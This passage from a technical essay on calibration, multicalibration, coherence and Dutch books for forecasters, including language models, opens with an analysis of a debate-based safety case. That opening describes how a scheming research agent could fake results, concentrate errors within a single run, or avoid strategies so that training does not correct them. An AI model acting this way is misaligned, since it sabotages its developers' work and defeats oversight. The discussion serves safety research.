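Continued training is also central to a proposed argument for the safety of advanced AI. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, sets out this argument. A safety case is a structured argument that a system won't cause unacceptable harm in a particular setting. This one concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by faking results.

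The developer first trains the agent through debates in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a simulated human judge decides. The agent then works in a data centre with no outside connection, for perhaps 12 hours at a time, and sends back a research paper. Debates check every action and the finished paper, and the developer retrains the agent every $k$ steps. The argument has four main claims:

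1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible strategies.
2. Debaters who play this well give wrong answers in at most a small fraction $\varepsilon'$ of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate below a slightly higher level $\varepsilon$ during use.
4. Errors at that rate can't add up to an unacceptable outcome.

The third claim draws on Christiano's idea of a low-stakes setting, where no small number of decisions matters much. If a single decision can do harm of at most $\rho$, he aims for a total loss, relative to a well-behaved system, of order $\rho k\sqrt T$. Buhl and colleagues allow for imperfect debate training and give a bound of order

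$$\rho k\sqrt T+\rho\,\varepsilon' T.$$

With constants set to one and $k=100$, the first term averages a tenth of the worst-case harm per decision over a million decisions, and falls to a thousandth only after 10 billion. The second term's average per decision never falls, however long training continues.

The conditions at the start of this section apply here too. The network isn't convex, so the $\sqrt T$ term is hoped for but not proven. Frequent debates solve the problem of late outcomes by using a judge's verdict in place of the truth, so the agent learns any mistake the judge makes consistently. Training could also fail if the agent avoided strategies to keep them from being reinforced, and Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to rule this out. They conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques.

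Even if the bound held, it would limit only the average error rate. Suppose each run of the data centre involves 10,000 actions, the error rate is one in 1,000, and sabotage takes 50 bad actions. If errors were independent, a run would contain about ten, and 50 would be extremely unlikely. But over 1,000 runs, the same average rate allows 10,000 errors, enough to fill one run, and a scheming agent would have reason to concentrate them. Retraining every 100 steps would interrupt such a burst, but the agent could take 100 bad actions first, twice as many as the sabotage needs. The fourth claim therefore needs a limit on errors within every run, and retraining intervals much shorter than the shortest harmful sequence.

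Buhl and colleagues accept that the third and fourth claims fail when a few errors can do great harm. A disastrous action might disable retraining, and then later data can't correct anything. They suggest applying the debate checks to candidate actions before the agent takes any of them, which would help with the third claim and partly with the fourth. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects more broadly that alignment researchers write safety cases to justify a finished system, whereas safety-critical industries use them throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. An average error rate, in particular, doesn't identify which errors would be dangerous.

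Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) observe in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that most regret guarantees assume mistakes are recoverable and rely on trying every kind of behaviour. In their model, each round's payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the learner tries to maximize the product of the payoffs instead of the sum. A payoff of 0.999 in every round gives a high average, but over 1,000 rounds it leaves only a 37 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe.

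Plaut and colleagues study a learner that can ask a mentor what to do. They prove that, in general, any algorithm either asks constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class that is learnable in the ordinary online sense, their algorithm's regret and rate of asking both approach zero. This addresses the objection about rare disasters, but it requires a mentor who knows the safe action. Humans may be unable to judge what a superhuman system does, which is why Buhl and colleagues turned to debate.

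## Calibration relative to limited tests

Defensive forecasting keeps errors small only on the tests chosen for it, and the choice of tests matters just as much for a frozen model. A forecaster can achieve plain calibration by estimating the base rate and stating it every time, which takes almost no computation and only about $1/\varepsilon^2$ outcomes for an error of $\varepsilon$. But plain calibration checks the errors only against the forecast. In the earlier example, a calibrated forecast of 30 percent covered both windy days, when it rained half the time, and calm days, when it rained 10 percent of the time, even though the two were easy to tell apart by looking outside.

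Stronger guarantees also check features of the case. Let a test be a weight $c(x,v)$ between −1 and 1 that may depend on the case $x$ and the forecast $v$. A forecaster $p$ passes a test class $C$ with tolerance $\varepsilon$ if

$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}\,[\,c(x,p(x))\,(y-p(x))\,]\,\bigr|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } c \text{ in } C.$$

A wind test, for example, assigns a weight of 1 to windy days and 0 to calm ones. If half the days are windy, the forecaster that always says 30 percent has an error of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 on this test, so it fails at a tolerance of 0.05.

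| The weights may depend on | Passing means that |
|---|---|
| nothing | the average forecast matches the average outcome |
| the forecast | the forecaster is calibrated |
| the case | the averages match within every group (multiaccuracy) |
| both | the forecaster is calibrated within every group (multicalibration) |

### Calibration within groups

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration to prevent a kind of discrimination. Suppose the members of a community are, on average, unlikely to repay a mortgage. A lender's model could give all of them the same low probability and be perfectly calibrated on the community, but the lender would then turn away every member who would have repaid.

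Their definition starts from a collection of groups, which may overlap. For each group and each forecast value $v$, the members of the group with forecast $v$ must have an average true probability within $\alpha$ of $v$. The forecaster may exclude at most a fraction $\alpha$ of each group from this requirement. The collection might contain every group definable by four attributes, or by a small decision tree. If the qualified members of the community form such a group, the forecasts for them must be accurate on average.

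The tolerance here is relative to the group's size. With an absolute tolerance of 0.05, as in the formula above, a forecaster could give a probability of 0 to events that always happen in a group that makes up 5 percent of the cases. But the stricter rule needs a minimum group size, because nobody can check calibration on a group with three members.

### Real and simulated outcomes

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) reaches nearly the same requirement from cryptography. In a hypothetical example, a medical board audits a model that predicts five-year survival. The board receives patient files with either the real outcomes or outcomes simulated by coin flips weighted by the model's probabilities. The model passes if no method in a given class can tell the real outcomes from the simulated ones.

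Let $A(x,y)$ be 1 if the board's method answers "real" for patient $x$ with outcome $y$, and 0 otherwise. The difference between how often it says "real" for real and for simulated outcomes works out to

$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigl[\,(A(x,1)-A(x,0))\,(y-p(x))\,\bigr].$$

So every such method is a test in the earlier sense, with weight $A(x,1)-A(x,0)$. How strong the requirement is depends on what the board may look at:

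1. If it sees only files and outcomes, the requirement is equivalent to multiaccuracy.
2. If it also sees the model's forecast for each file, the requirement is equivalent to multicalibration, with some change in the tolerances.
3. It may also be able to ask the model about patients who are not in the files.
4. At the top level, it can read the model's code.

### Patching a forecaster

A simple algorithm makes any forecaster pass any test class:

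1. Start with an existing model's forecasts, or with 50 percent for every case.
2. Estimate the error $\Delta=\mathbb{E}[c(x,p(x))(y-p(x))]$ on each test.
3. If no error exceeds $\varepsilon$ in size, stop.
4. Otherwise take a test that fails and change every forecast from $p(x)$ to $p(x)+\Delta\,c(x,p(x))$, moving any result outside the range from 0 to 1 back to the nearest end.
5. Return to step 2 with the new forecasts.

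Correcting one test can spoil another, so it isn't obvious that this ever ends. The proof tracks squared loss. Expanding the square, as in the proof about post-processing gaps, shows that a patch lowers the expected loss by at least

$$2\Delta^2-\Delta^2\,\mathbb{E}[c^2]\ \ge\ \Delta^2\ >\ \varepsilon^2.$$

With a tolerance of 0.05, each patch lowers the squared loss by at least 0.05 squared, or 0.0025. Squared loss is always between 0 and 1, so there can be at most 400 patches. A forecaster who starts from 50 percent everywhere has a loss of 0.25 and needs at most 100. Dwork and colleagues take steps half as long, which guarantees three quarters of that drop per patch.

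In the wind example, suppose there is one test for windy days and one for calm days. The first patch raises the forecast on windy days from 30 to 40 percent, and the second lowers it on calm days to 20 percent. Both errors are then exactly 0.05, so the algorithm stops. The squared loss has fallen from 0.21 to 0.18, but the forecasts are still 10 points off because the tolerance is absolute. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead shift a group by its full average gap, which would take the forecasts straight to 50 and 10 percent.

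Patching also suits a network that is already accurate. If its squared loss is 0.10, at most 40 patches are possible at a tolerance of 0.05. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that making a model multicalibrated raises its squared error by less than $6\alpha$, a margin that comes from rounding the forecasts. They also show that if patching changes the forecasts a lot, it improves them. By contrast, fairness rules that require equal error rates across groups can force a model to become less accurate.

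### How many outcomes patching needs

Hoeffding's inequality shows that about 34,000 outcomes are enough in one round to estimate the errors on 1,000 tests to within 0.025, all at once and with 95 percent confidence. A million tests require only about 56,000, because the number of outcomes grows with the logarithm of the number of tests.

The rounds are harder to account for when choosing a sample size. After the first patch, the forecasts depend on the sample, and so do the groups of cases that share a forecast. Reusing the sample can then lead the algorithm to patch errors that exist only in that sample. A fresh sample for each of 100 rounds would avoid this but require 3.4 million outcomes. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead reuse one sample through a mechanism based on differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect the answers. The algorithm submits its current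 average forecast for a group, and the mechanism returns a corrected number only if that forecast is far off. For a minimum group size of $\gamma$, this reduces the required sample from order $1/(\alpha^6\gamma^6)$ to order $1/(\alpha^{5.5}\gamma^{1.5})$, times a logarithm of the number of groups in both cases. With $\alpha=0.1$ and groups of at least 5 percent, this is a reduction by a factor of about two million, ignoring constants.

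*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that the minimum number of outcomes needed for multicalibration is of order $1/\varepsilon^3$, apart from logarithmic factors, compared with $1/\varepsilon^2$ for plain calibration. This result measures error as the expected calibration error within each group, weighted by the group's share of the cases. At $\varepsilon=0.01$ and with constants set to one, multicalibration needs a million outcomes and plain calibration needs 10,000. The 2017 algorithm, converted to the same measure, would need about $10^{14}$.

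A forecaster needs extra data only when the number of groups grows as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. Three groups divide the cases into at most eight cells, one for each combination of memberships, and a forecaster can estimate the frequency in each cell, but thirty groups can make a billion cells. The lower bound uses a number of groups that grows only like a power of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, and a true probability that rises with the input. A forecaster who does well on all those groups must have recovered almost the whole probability curve, and so can't save data by merging nearby cases.

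The method that reaches $1/\varepsilon^3$ applies online-to-batch conversion to an online algorithm. Using the harder online setting does not worsen the rate, because the best achievable total error for online multicalibration grows as $T^{2/3}$, which gives an average error of $\varepsilon$ after about $1/\varepsilon^3$ rounds. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* shows that three groups are enough to force that rate if membership may depend on the forecast. If the number of groups is fixed and membership depends only on the case, a forecaster can run a separate calibration algorithm for each combination of group memberships and keep the faster rate of plain calibration.

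### Networks that pass without patching

The patching argument also suggests when a large network should pass such tests without extra work. The best network of a given size is the one with the lowest expected squared loss. If it fails some test at a tolerance of 0.05, and another 1,000 units could compute that test and apply the correction, then the best network with 1,000 more units has a loss that is lower by more than 0.0025. The best loss starts at 0.25 or less and can't fall below zero, so in a series of sizes that increase by 1,000 units, at most 100 of the best networks can fail such a test. Among the 10,000 sizes from 1,000 units to 10 million, at least 99 percent of the best networks therefore pass every test that simple.

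This extends the reasoning about post-processing gaps from functions of the forecast to functions of the case. It has the same weakness, because nobody has shown that gradient descent finds a network that no small patch can improve. The guarantee is also weak for small groups because its tolerance is absolute.

The good calibration of base language models doesn't show that they are calibrated within each group either. Those experiments grouped answers by confidence over a whole dataset, so a model that was overconfident about chemistry and equally underconfident about history could have passed. For a short list of groups that matter, measuring calibration on each one directly takes few resources and is more reliable than the argument from size.

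### Finding a violated test

Step 2 of the algorithm tries every test, which is practical only if the list is short enough. With 100 yes-or-no attributes, there are about 63 million groups defined by the answers to four of them, and a computer can check them all, but there are about $2\times10^{16}$ groups defined by the answers to ten.

A faster search would have to exploit some structure in the tests. If we treat the model's errors as labels to be predicted, a violated test is a rule that correlates with these labels, though it may fit them badly. Weak agnostic learning is the problem of finding a rule that does somewhat better than chance when some rule in a known class does. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm for either this problem or multicalibration gives an efficient algorithm for the other. Agnostic learning is hard for many natural classes of rules.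 Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the worst-case running time grows at least like some fixed power of the number of groups, so no shortcut works for every collection of groups.

An auditor can still train a second network to predict the first one's errors. If the second network succeeds, the auditor can use its predictions to correct the first. If it fails, the auditor can't tell whether the class contains no violated test or training failed to find one.

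Tests that query the model raise a different difficulty. A patch then has to include copies of the earlier model to answer the queries, so the model can grow by a factor of about $2q$ per patch when each test makes $q$ queries. With ten queries and 100 patches, the bound on its size is more than $10^{132}$ times the size of a test. Dwork and colleagues give evidence that some growth of this kind is unavoidable. In their construction, the outcomes for one set of inputs are the answers to an easy problem, those for the next set are the answers to a slightly harder problem, and so on. A fast test can check the hard answers by asking the model for the easier ones, so passing a series of fast tests forces the model to solve problems that no fast program can solve. (The proof assumes that one standard problem, counting cliques in a graph, is as hard as it seems.)

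Auditors of tools such as the risk scores used in American courts can run much stronger tests if they can query the model than if they see only its past forecasts, even with the same computing power.

### Forecasts with many outcomes

Testing becomes hard even without groups when each forecast is a list of probabilities. Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum (2024) prove in *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* that telling a perfectly calibrated model from one that is far from calibrated takes a number of samples exponential in the number of outcomes $k$. Checking each outcome separately is easy but misses many calibration errors. For example, an image classifier might give "cat" and "dog" each a probability of 20 or 40 percent, with all four combinations equally common. Cats and dogs can each turn up exactly as often as forecast, yet when the classifier gives both 20 percent, the image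 may show a cat or a dog only 20 percent of the time instead of 40.

A user may care about any set of labels, such as all the animals, so it is natural to require calibration for every set. Gopalan and colleagues show that if the tests use sharp thresholds, such as "the total for this set is above 70 percent", checking them is as hard as agnostic learning of halfspaces, which probably has no efficient solution. Replacing the thresholds with slowly varying weights makes the problem feasible. Their algorithm runs in time $k^{O(1/\alpha)}$ for a tolerance of $\alpha$, which is polynomial in $k$ but grows quickly as the tolerance shrinks. They also show, under standard assumptions, that no algorithm can be polynomial in both $k$ and $1/\alpha$.

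*(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard* (Hazan and Kakade, 2012) uses game theory to derive a similar limit for the online version. The forecaster predicts the moves of two players, and each player then makes a nearly best response to what the forecast implies about the other. If the forecaster is calibrated, its forecasts must match the resulting play. A forecast that matches the best responses to itself is close to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve alone. A calibration algorithm whose total running time was polynomial in both the number of outcomes and $1/\varepsilon$ would therefore find approximate equilibria efficiently, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. This result holds even for a forgiving measure of calibration, and it doesn't conflict with Peng's method, which runs in time polynomial in the number of outcomes only for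 a fixed $\varepsilon$.

Not every hard problem about calibration is hopeless in practice. Although computing the distance from calibration exactly is NP-hard, Qiao also gives a polynomial-time method for approximating it as closely as desired. (Checking coherence is hard too, for reasons the next section explains.)

### Labels from a secret key

A forecaster can pass every test anyone can run and still predict no better than chance. For example, a cipher might use a 128-bit secret key to turn each input into a label, 0 or 1. If the cipher is secure, nobody without the key can predict a new label noticeably better than chance, however many old ones they have seen. A forecaster who says 50 percent every time then has almost no error on any test they can construct, so the patching algorithm stops before its first patch. Someone with the key can predict every label correctly, which gives a squared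 loss of 0, compared with 0.25 for the forecaster.

More data would not help. Each labelled case rules out about half of the wrong keys, so after 150 cases the chance that any wrong key still fits is roughly one in four million. The total regret of a Bayesian mixture over all the keys would be at most 128 ln 2, or about 89 nats, but nobody can do the computation, which involves $3.4\times10^{38}$ hypotheses.

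The example also shows that an efficient test can exist but be hard to find. A short program with the right key written into it is an efficient test that the 50 percent forecaster fails. A class that contains all small programs includes this test, so the forecaster is not multicalibrated with respect to that class, even though finding the test would mean breaking the cipher.

*How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* (Fortnow, 2026) uses pseudorandomness to explain why training leads to probabilities at all. Fortnow models a trained network as a program that efficiently computes the probability of any text, with the weights as stored advice, and never gives any text a probability too close to zero. Suppose the training texts are $n$-bit strings from a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long string that looks random. Each string has a new seed, so the weights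 can't just store it. Fortnow proves that if the network's log loss on these strings is no higher than that of uniform guessing, the network's distribution must be almost exactly uniform.

The proof turns the network into a test. Let $\mu(x)$ be the probability it gives to string $x$, and consider

$$h(x)=\log_2\frac{2^{-n}}{\mu(x)},$$

the number of extra bits the network loses on $x$ compared with uniform guessing. On the generator's strings, the average of $h$ is zero or less, by assumption. On truly random strings, the average is the divergence between the uniform distribution and the network, which is never negative. If this divergence were noticeable, the two averages would differ, and computing $h$ would tell the generator's strings from random ones. No efficient program can do that, so the divergence is negligible.

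With a 128-bit seed and strings of a million bits, the uniform distribution is 999,872 bits away from the true one, yet no efficient network can do noticeably better. In Fortnow's interpretation, a learner limited to efficient computation has to treat complexity as randomness, as people do when they call the weather random. The theorem supports this for an extreme case, but it doesn't establish how much of the uncertainty in a language model's forecasts comes from such complexity and how much from missing data or poor training.

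It also assumes that the network fits at least as well as uniform guessing, which is easy here but not in general. Fortnow points out that when every case uses the same key, a network with the key in its weights would fit perfectly, and a training procedure that always found the best network would break the cipher. So if secure ciphers exist, efficient training can't always find the best efficient network. This limits the argument that large networks pass simple tests, because that argument was about the best network of each size.

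### Whether passing efficient tests is enough

For a user with the same limits as the tests, forecasts that pass them provide most of what the true probabilities would. Suppose a user decides whether to carry an umbrella using a rule that may depend on the wind as well as the forecast. If the rule and its payoffs are simple enough to be in the test class, the average payoff the user calculates from the forecasts matches the real one to within the tolerance. This solves the earlier problem of the person who carries an umbrella only in calm weather, provided that the tests include the wind as an input.

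Dwork and colleagues see the same result from its less comfortable side: a model can be wrong in a way that no efficient inspection detects. Whether that matters depends on who else is involved. A gambler with the key who bets against the 50 percent forecaster, at even odds, wins every bet. A bookmaker or an insurer therefore needs a test class as strong as its best-informed customer, whereas someone deciding about an umbrella can usually stop much earlier, since the weather isn't trying to win. (Logical induction, covered later, builds the opponent into the definition, with polynomial-time traders as the tests.)

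The class of feasible tests also changes over time. If the key leaks, anyone can run a test on which the forecaster's error is 0.5, although neither its forecasts nor the labels have changed.

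## Coherence and its relation to calibration

Every test so far compares forecasts with outcomes, and a forecast about 2035 won't have an outcome for years. We can check coherence without outcomes. If a forecaster gives a 60 percent chance that it will rain tomorrow and a 60 percent chance that it won't, we know today that the two numbers can't both be right. But coherence is too loosely linked to calibration to substitute for it when outcomes are late or missing.

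### Dutch books

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti connected coherence with betting in 1937. Suppose a forecaster must accept any bet at its stated probabilities, on either side. A unit bet on an event with probability $p$ costs $p$ and pays 1 if the event happens. If the forecaster's probabilities for rain and no rain sum to 1.20, someone who sells it a unit bet on each collects 1.20 and pays out exactly 1, for a profit of 0.20 whether or not it rains. A set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens is called a Dutch book. De Finetti's theorem says that probabilities for a finite collection of events are coherent if and only if there is no Dutch book against them.

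Half of the theorem is easy. If the probabilities come from one distribution, every bet has an expected profit of zero under that distribution, so no combination of bets can profit in every case. For the other half, it helps to ask how much a bettor can guarantee. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, list the cases that the events can distinguish and let $M_{ij}$ be 1 if event $i$ happens in case $j$ and 0 otherwise. With stakes $b_i$, negative for bets against an event, the largest guaranteed profit per unit staked is

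$$\max_{\sum_i|b_i|\le 1}\ \min_j\ \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij}-p_i).$$

This is a linear program, which a computer solves quickly unless the number of cases is huge. The minimax theorem behind Hart's proof shows that it equals

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_i\ \Bigl|\sum_j M_{ij}\pi_j-p_i\Bigr|,$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all probability distributions on the cases. The second expression is the distance to the nearest coherent forecasts, measured by the largest change to any single probability. If the guaranteed profit is zero, the distance is zero too, so the forecasts are coherent.

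In one of their examples, a language model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a stock's return would fall between minus one standard deviation and zero, and 0.3833 that it would fall between zero and plus one. It gave 0.8167 for the whole range, although the two parts add up to only 0.7833. A bettor can buy a third of a unit on each part and sell a third of a unit on the whole range. The payouts always cancel, and the bettor keeps a third of the difference in price, or 0.0111. To make the three forecasts coherent, at least one of them must change by at least that much.

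Incoherence also makes forecasts less accurate. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, extends a known result with a short proof that replacing incoherent forecasts with the closest coherent ones (those requiring the least total squared change) lowers their total squared loss in every possible case, by at least the sum of the squared changes. For the three stock forecasts, that lower bound is only about 0.0004 because their inconsistencies are small. Coherent forecasts can still have large errors. Andrews and Sarkar's example is a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 percent.

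### The Bayesian who is certain of being calibrated

The classic link between coherence and calibration is Dawid's 1982 theorem that a coherent Bayesian is certain of being calibrated in the long run. In its full form, the theorem applies to test days selected by any rule that decides whether to include a day before its weather is known, such as days with a forecast near 30 percent or days that follow rain. The forecaster assigns probability one to the claim that, if the rule selects infinitely many days, the average forecast and the frequency of rain on those days converge.

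The proof treats the errors as winnings in a fair game. By the forecaster's own lights, each day's error $y-p$ has an expected value of zero given everything that came before, so errors on different days are uncorrelated. Dawid divides the first selected error by 1, the second by 2, the third by 3 and so on. Each error has a variance of at most 1/4, so the variance of the running sum never exceeds

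$$\frac14\Bigl(1+\frac1{2^2}+\frac1{3^2}+\cdots\Bigr)=\frac{\pi^2}{24}.$$

A fair game with bounded variance converges with probability one, and a standard lemma then implies that the plain average of the errors goes to zero. There is also a finite version: over 1,000 selected days, the forecaster must give a probability of at most about four in a billion to a gap of more than 0.1 between the average forecast and the frequency of rain.

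The theorem depends on feedback. If a forecaster with the earlier mixture, which gives equal weight to "always 90 percent" and "always 10 percent", had to make the whole year's forecasts in advance, every forecast would be 50 percent. The forecaster would be coherent but certain of being miscalibrated, because it would expect rain on either about 90 percent or about 10 percent of days. A frozen model that receives no outcomes for its forecasts is in a similar position, so coherence alone is no reason to expect calibration.

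Even with feedback, the theorem describes only what the forecaster believes. With daily updates, the same mixture was still off by about 40 percentage points when the chance of rain each day was an independent 50%, and it had assigned that failure probability zero.

Dawid found it disturbing that a coherent forecaster must give zero probability to being miscalibrated in the long run. Many Bayesians accept some form of Cromwell's rule, which forbids giving zero probability to anything that could happen, and miscalibration is common. Suppose it rains on 20 percent of the days on which a forecaster says 30 percent. The sensible response is to start saying 20 percent, but the forecaster has already conditioned on that record and still arrived at 30, so recalibrating would be incoherent. Dawid recommended treating one's own probabilities as tentatively as those of a statistical system and replacing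 them when they fail, while admitting that this breaks the rules of coherence. Only a prior that stays calibrated on every sequence would avoid the conflict, and Oakes (1985) showed that no such prior exists.

*Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot, 2013) turns this worry into an objection to Bayesianism as a theory of rationality. Almost any reasonable Bayesian will learn the bias of a coin from enough tosses, but open-minded Bayesians typically fail at the much harder problem of working out, one digit at a time, whether an endless binary sequence encodes a rational number. Yet Bayesians are equally certain that they will succeed at both. For calibration, Belot adds his result that every forecaster is miscalibrated on topologically typical sequences. So if rationality requires coherence, it requires forecasters to be certain that they will succeed at a task where failure is typical.

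Kadane, in a comment published with Dawid's paper, doesn't find the certainty unreasonable. He reads it as the belief that in the infinitely distant future one will have learned everything that can be learned about tomorrow's rain. He also points out that nobody could write down the required distribution, since it would have to specify a response to every future discovery in meteorology.

In *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues criticize Belot's use of topology. A forecaster who believes the coin is fair, as in the earlier example, gives probability one to a topologically small set of sequences, which violates the standard of modesty they attribute to Belot. A stricter version would require giving probability zero to every topologically small set. A forecaster who obeyed it would be certain that the frequency of heads will swing forever between values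 near 0 and values near 1, and no evidence could change this. They suggest measuring modesty by whether shared evidence would bring people who disagree closer to agreement.

Other replies change the theory of belief. One drops countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many exclusive events add up to the probability that one of them happens. Without this rule, Bayesians can doubt that they will converge to the truth. In *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision*, Weatherson (2015) accepts the objection against Bayesians with precise probabilities but argues that it doesn't carry over neatly to those with imprecise ones.

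The reply about topology seems right, but it doesn't answer Dawid's original worry, which didn't involve topology. Dropping countable additivity doesn't answer it either, because the bound of four in a billion over 1,000 days doesn't use that assumption. But the worry matters little in practice for trained forecasters. Dawid considered the dilemma harmless for a statistical system, which its users can test against outcomes and discard.

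### Neither property implies the other

Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, uses two counterexamples to settle what coherence implies about actual, as opposed to expected, calibration. Both are easy to restate in terms of rain.

Suppose it rains on half of all days, and a model answers two questions each morning. It answers "Will it rain?" with 0 percent before dry days and 100 percent before rainy ones. It always answers "Will it stay dry?" with 50 percent. The answers to each question are perfectly calibrated, but the two probabilities add up to 50 percent on dry days and 150 percent on rainy ones, so a bettor can make a guaranteed profit every morning.

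A coherent model can still be poorly calibrated. Suppose it rains on 10 percent of days, and a model gives a 90 percent chance of rain and a 10 percent chance of dry weather every morning. Its forecasts are always coherent because the two probabilities sum to 1, but its expected calibration error is 0.8, the gap between the 90 percent forecast and the 10 percent frequency of rain.

The first model's answers add up to 100 percent on average, and Kato shows that this follows from calibration. If the answers to every question are calibrated, each question's average answer equals the frequency of its event. The frequencies come from one distribution, so the average answers must be coherent even when the answers on a particular day are incoherent.

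### Proving miscalibration without outcomes

This fact lets us detect some miscalibration without outcomes. Kato mentions an audit of Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. When queried separately about three mutually exclusive labels, Jev returned probabilities that added up to 1.14 on average. The true frequencies can't add up to more than 1, so the average probabilities are too high by at least 0.14 in total. The expected calibration error, averaged over the three questions, is therefore at least 0.047, whatever the correct labels are.

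More miscalibration comes to light if the bettor's stakes may vary with the answers. Suppose the following four pairs of answers are equally common.

| "Will it rain?" | "Will it stay dry?" | Bets | Guaranteed profit per unit staked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | buy rain | 0 |
| 100% | 50% | sell rain | 0 |
| 0% | 75% | buy both | 0.125 |
| 100% | 25% | sell both | 0.125 |

The answers add up to 100 percent on average, so their averages alone cannot show a calibration error. But the bettor in the table follows a fixed rule for each question, such as "buy rain whenever its price is 0", and is guaranteed an average profit of 1/16. (The last column counts half a unit for each question, whether or not the bettor uses it.) If the answers to each question were calibrated, the price would be right on average whenever the rule applied, so the rule could not make an expected profit. The average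 calibration error of the two questions is therefore at least 1/16. Kato proves that no larger bound follows from these answers, and that for any model with finitely many possible answers, the best provable bound equals the largest guaranteed profit from rules of this kind.

The restriction on the bettor is essential because someone who looked at both answers before choosing either stake could make 3/16, which is also the pairs' average distance from coherence. An auditor who reported that distance as a calibration error for the separate questions would be claiming three times the error that anyone could prove from the answers.

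The method can't identify which question has the wrong answers, since the errors could always lie entirely in the answers to the other one. It also provides no information about a single question whose answer is uncertain, because any stated probabilities would be calibrated under some possible outcomes.

The best bound is unstable in the same way as expected calibration error. If the first model in the previous subsection answers 49.9 and 50.1 percent to the second question instead of always 50, the bound jumps from 0 to about 0.25, and rounding the answers to whole percentages brings it back to 0. Kato's remedy limits how quickly a stake may change with the answer, which resembles smooth calibration error. A small change in the answers then changes the bound only slightly. The new bound is smaller than the best bound, but it is positive in exactly the same cases.

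To turn this into a test, Kato's algorithm learns the stakes from earlier items, fixes them before it sees the next item's answers, and counts each item's worst-case profit. It then bets part of an imaginary capital on the profit exceeding a level $\tau$. If the calibration error were at most $\tau$, the capital would have at most a 1 in 140 chance of ever growing 140-fold. If it does grow that much, the auditor can certify, at that error rate, that the calibration error is above $\tau$. The guarantee assumes that the items are independent draws from one distribution.

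Kato preregistered a study of four models on two public datasets, AG News with four topics and DBpedia with 14 categories. The models answered a multiple-choice question about each text and separate questions about whether it did or did not belong to each category. The table gives the certified lower bounds on the average calibration error of these questions.

| Model | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|
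| Jev (commercial decision model) | 0.029 | not tested |
| Eikos-4B (open-weight decision model) | 0.095 | 0.054 |
| Qwen3.5-4B (base model of Eikos) | 0.185 | 0.194 |
| DeBERTa (text classifier) | 0.070 | 0.032 |

All seven certificates were positive, and each became so after 170 to 1,580 items. The eighth combination didn't meet the preregistered criterion in a pilot, so Kato didn't collect data for it. The certificates were between a half and nine tenths of the calibration errors he estimated using the correct labels, so on these data logic alone was enough to detect a large part of the miscalibration.

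A much simpler bettor with fixed stakes came within 0.01 of every certificate, so nearly all the miscalibration this method could prove was in the average answers. An auditor without labels might reasonably start by checking whether those averages are coherent. Passing the check doesn't prove that a model is calibrated, since the model that always gives a 90 percent chance of rain would pass too. A perfectly calibrated model can also fail if the auditor gets the logic wrong, for example by assuming that the listed categories cover every text when they don't.

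### Measurements on language models

Andrews and Sarkar measured Dutch-book profit on 15 language models. They took 100 combinations of a stock and a trading day from late 2025, showed each model the stock's previous 60 daily returns, and asked about the next day's return. Three cut-offs, at minus one, zero and plus one standard deviation, divide the possible returns into four ranges. These ranges give 14 possible events, and each model answered a question about each event in a separate session. Separate sessions resemble ordinary use, where related questions come from different people.

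GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, was the most coherent, with an average guaranteed profit of 0.0021 per unit staked. Though small, this is about 40 times as much as rounding to four decimal places could cause. For the least coherent model, Mistral Small 3.2, the average was 0.199, roughly 100 times as high. Since the guaranteed profit equals the distance from coherence, at least one of that model's 14 answers would typically have to move by about 20 percentage points to make the set coherent.

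The models' squared losses were much closer together, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the ranking by coherence was almost the same as the ranking by accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The spread in squared loss is smaller partly because a model can be very incoherent without losing much accuracy. Moving one answer out of 14 by 0.2 is guaranteed to lower the average squared loss by only about 0.003. Coherence is also easier to measure because the randomness of the outcomes doesn't affect it. The data clearly separated 101 of the 105 pairs of models by profit, but only 32 by squared loss.

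The same model can be more or less coherent depending on how someone asks. Andrews and Sarkar ran these experiments on GPT-OSS-120B:

- Putting all 14 questions in one prompt reduced the profit almost to zero.
- Adding a count of past returns in each range lowered it, but telling the model to do the counting itself raised it.
- A real news headline about the company raised it considerably.
- Most of seven notes that should have made no difference raised it too, some by a factor of about ten. One mentioned that the user had drunk coffee that morning, and another that the user's phone battery was at 70 percent.

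The largest increases in incoherence came from a user's gut feeling that "the probability is around 70%" and from a user's optimism about the stock. The first probably pulled the answers for both an event and its opposite toward 70 percent, making them add up to more than 100 percent. Averaging five answers to each question helped only a little, because 95 percent of the answers were identical all five times. Questions that linked two stocks or several days increased incoherence further. The good calibration of base models on separate trivia questions doesn't show that their answers to related questions are coherent, and these results suggest that they often won't be.

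Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, asked about real events and checked ten kinds of logical relationship. They score a violation by the profit it would yield against a market that prices bets logarithmically. For an event with probability $p$ and its opposite with probability $q$, that profit is

$$-2\ln\Bigl(\sqrt{p(1-q)}+\sqrt{(1-p)\,q}\Bigr).$$

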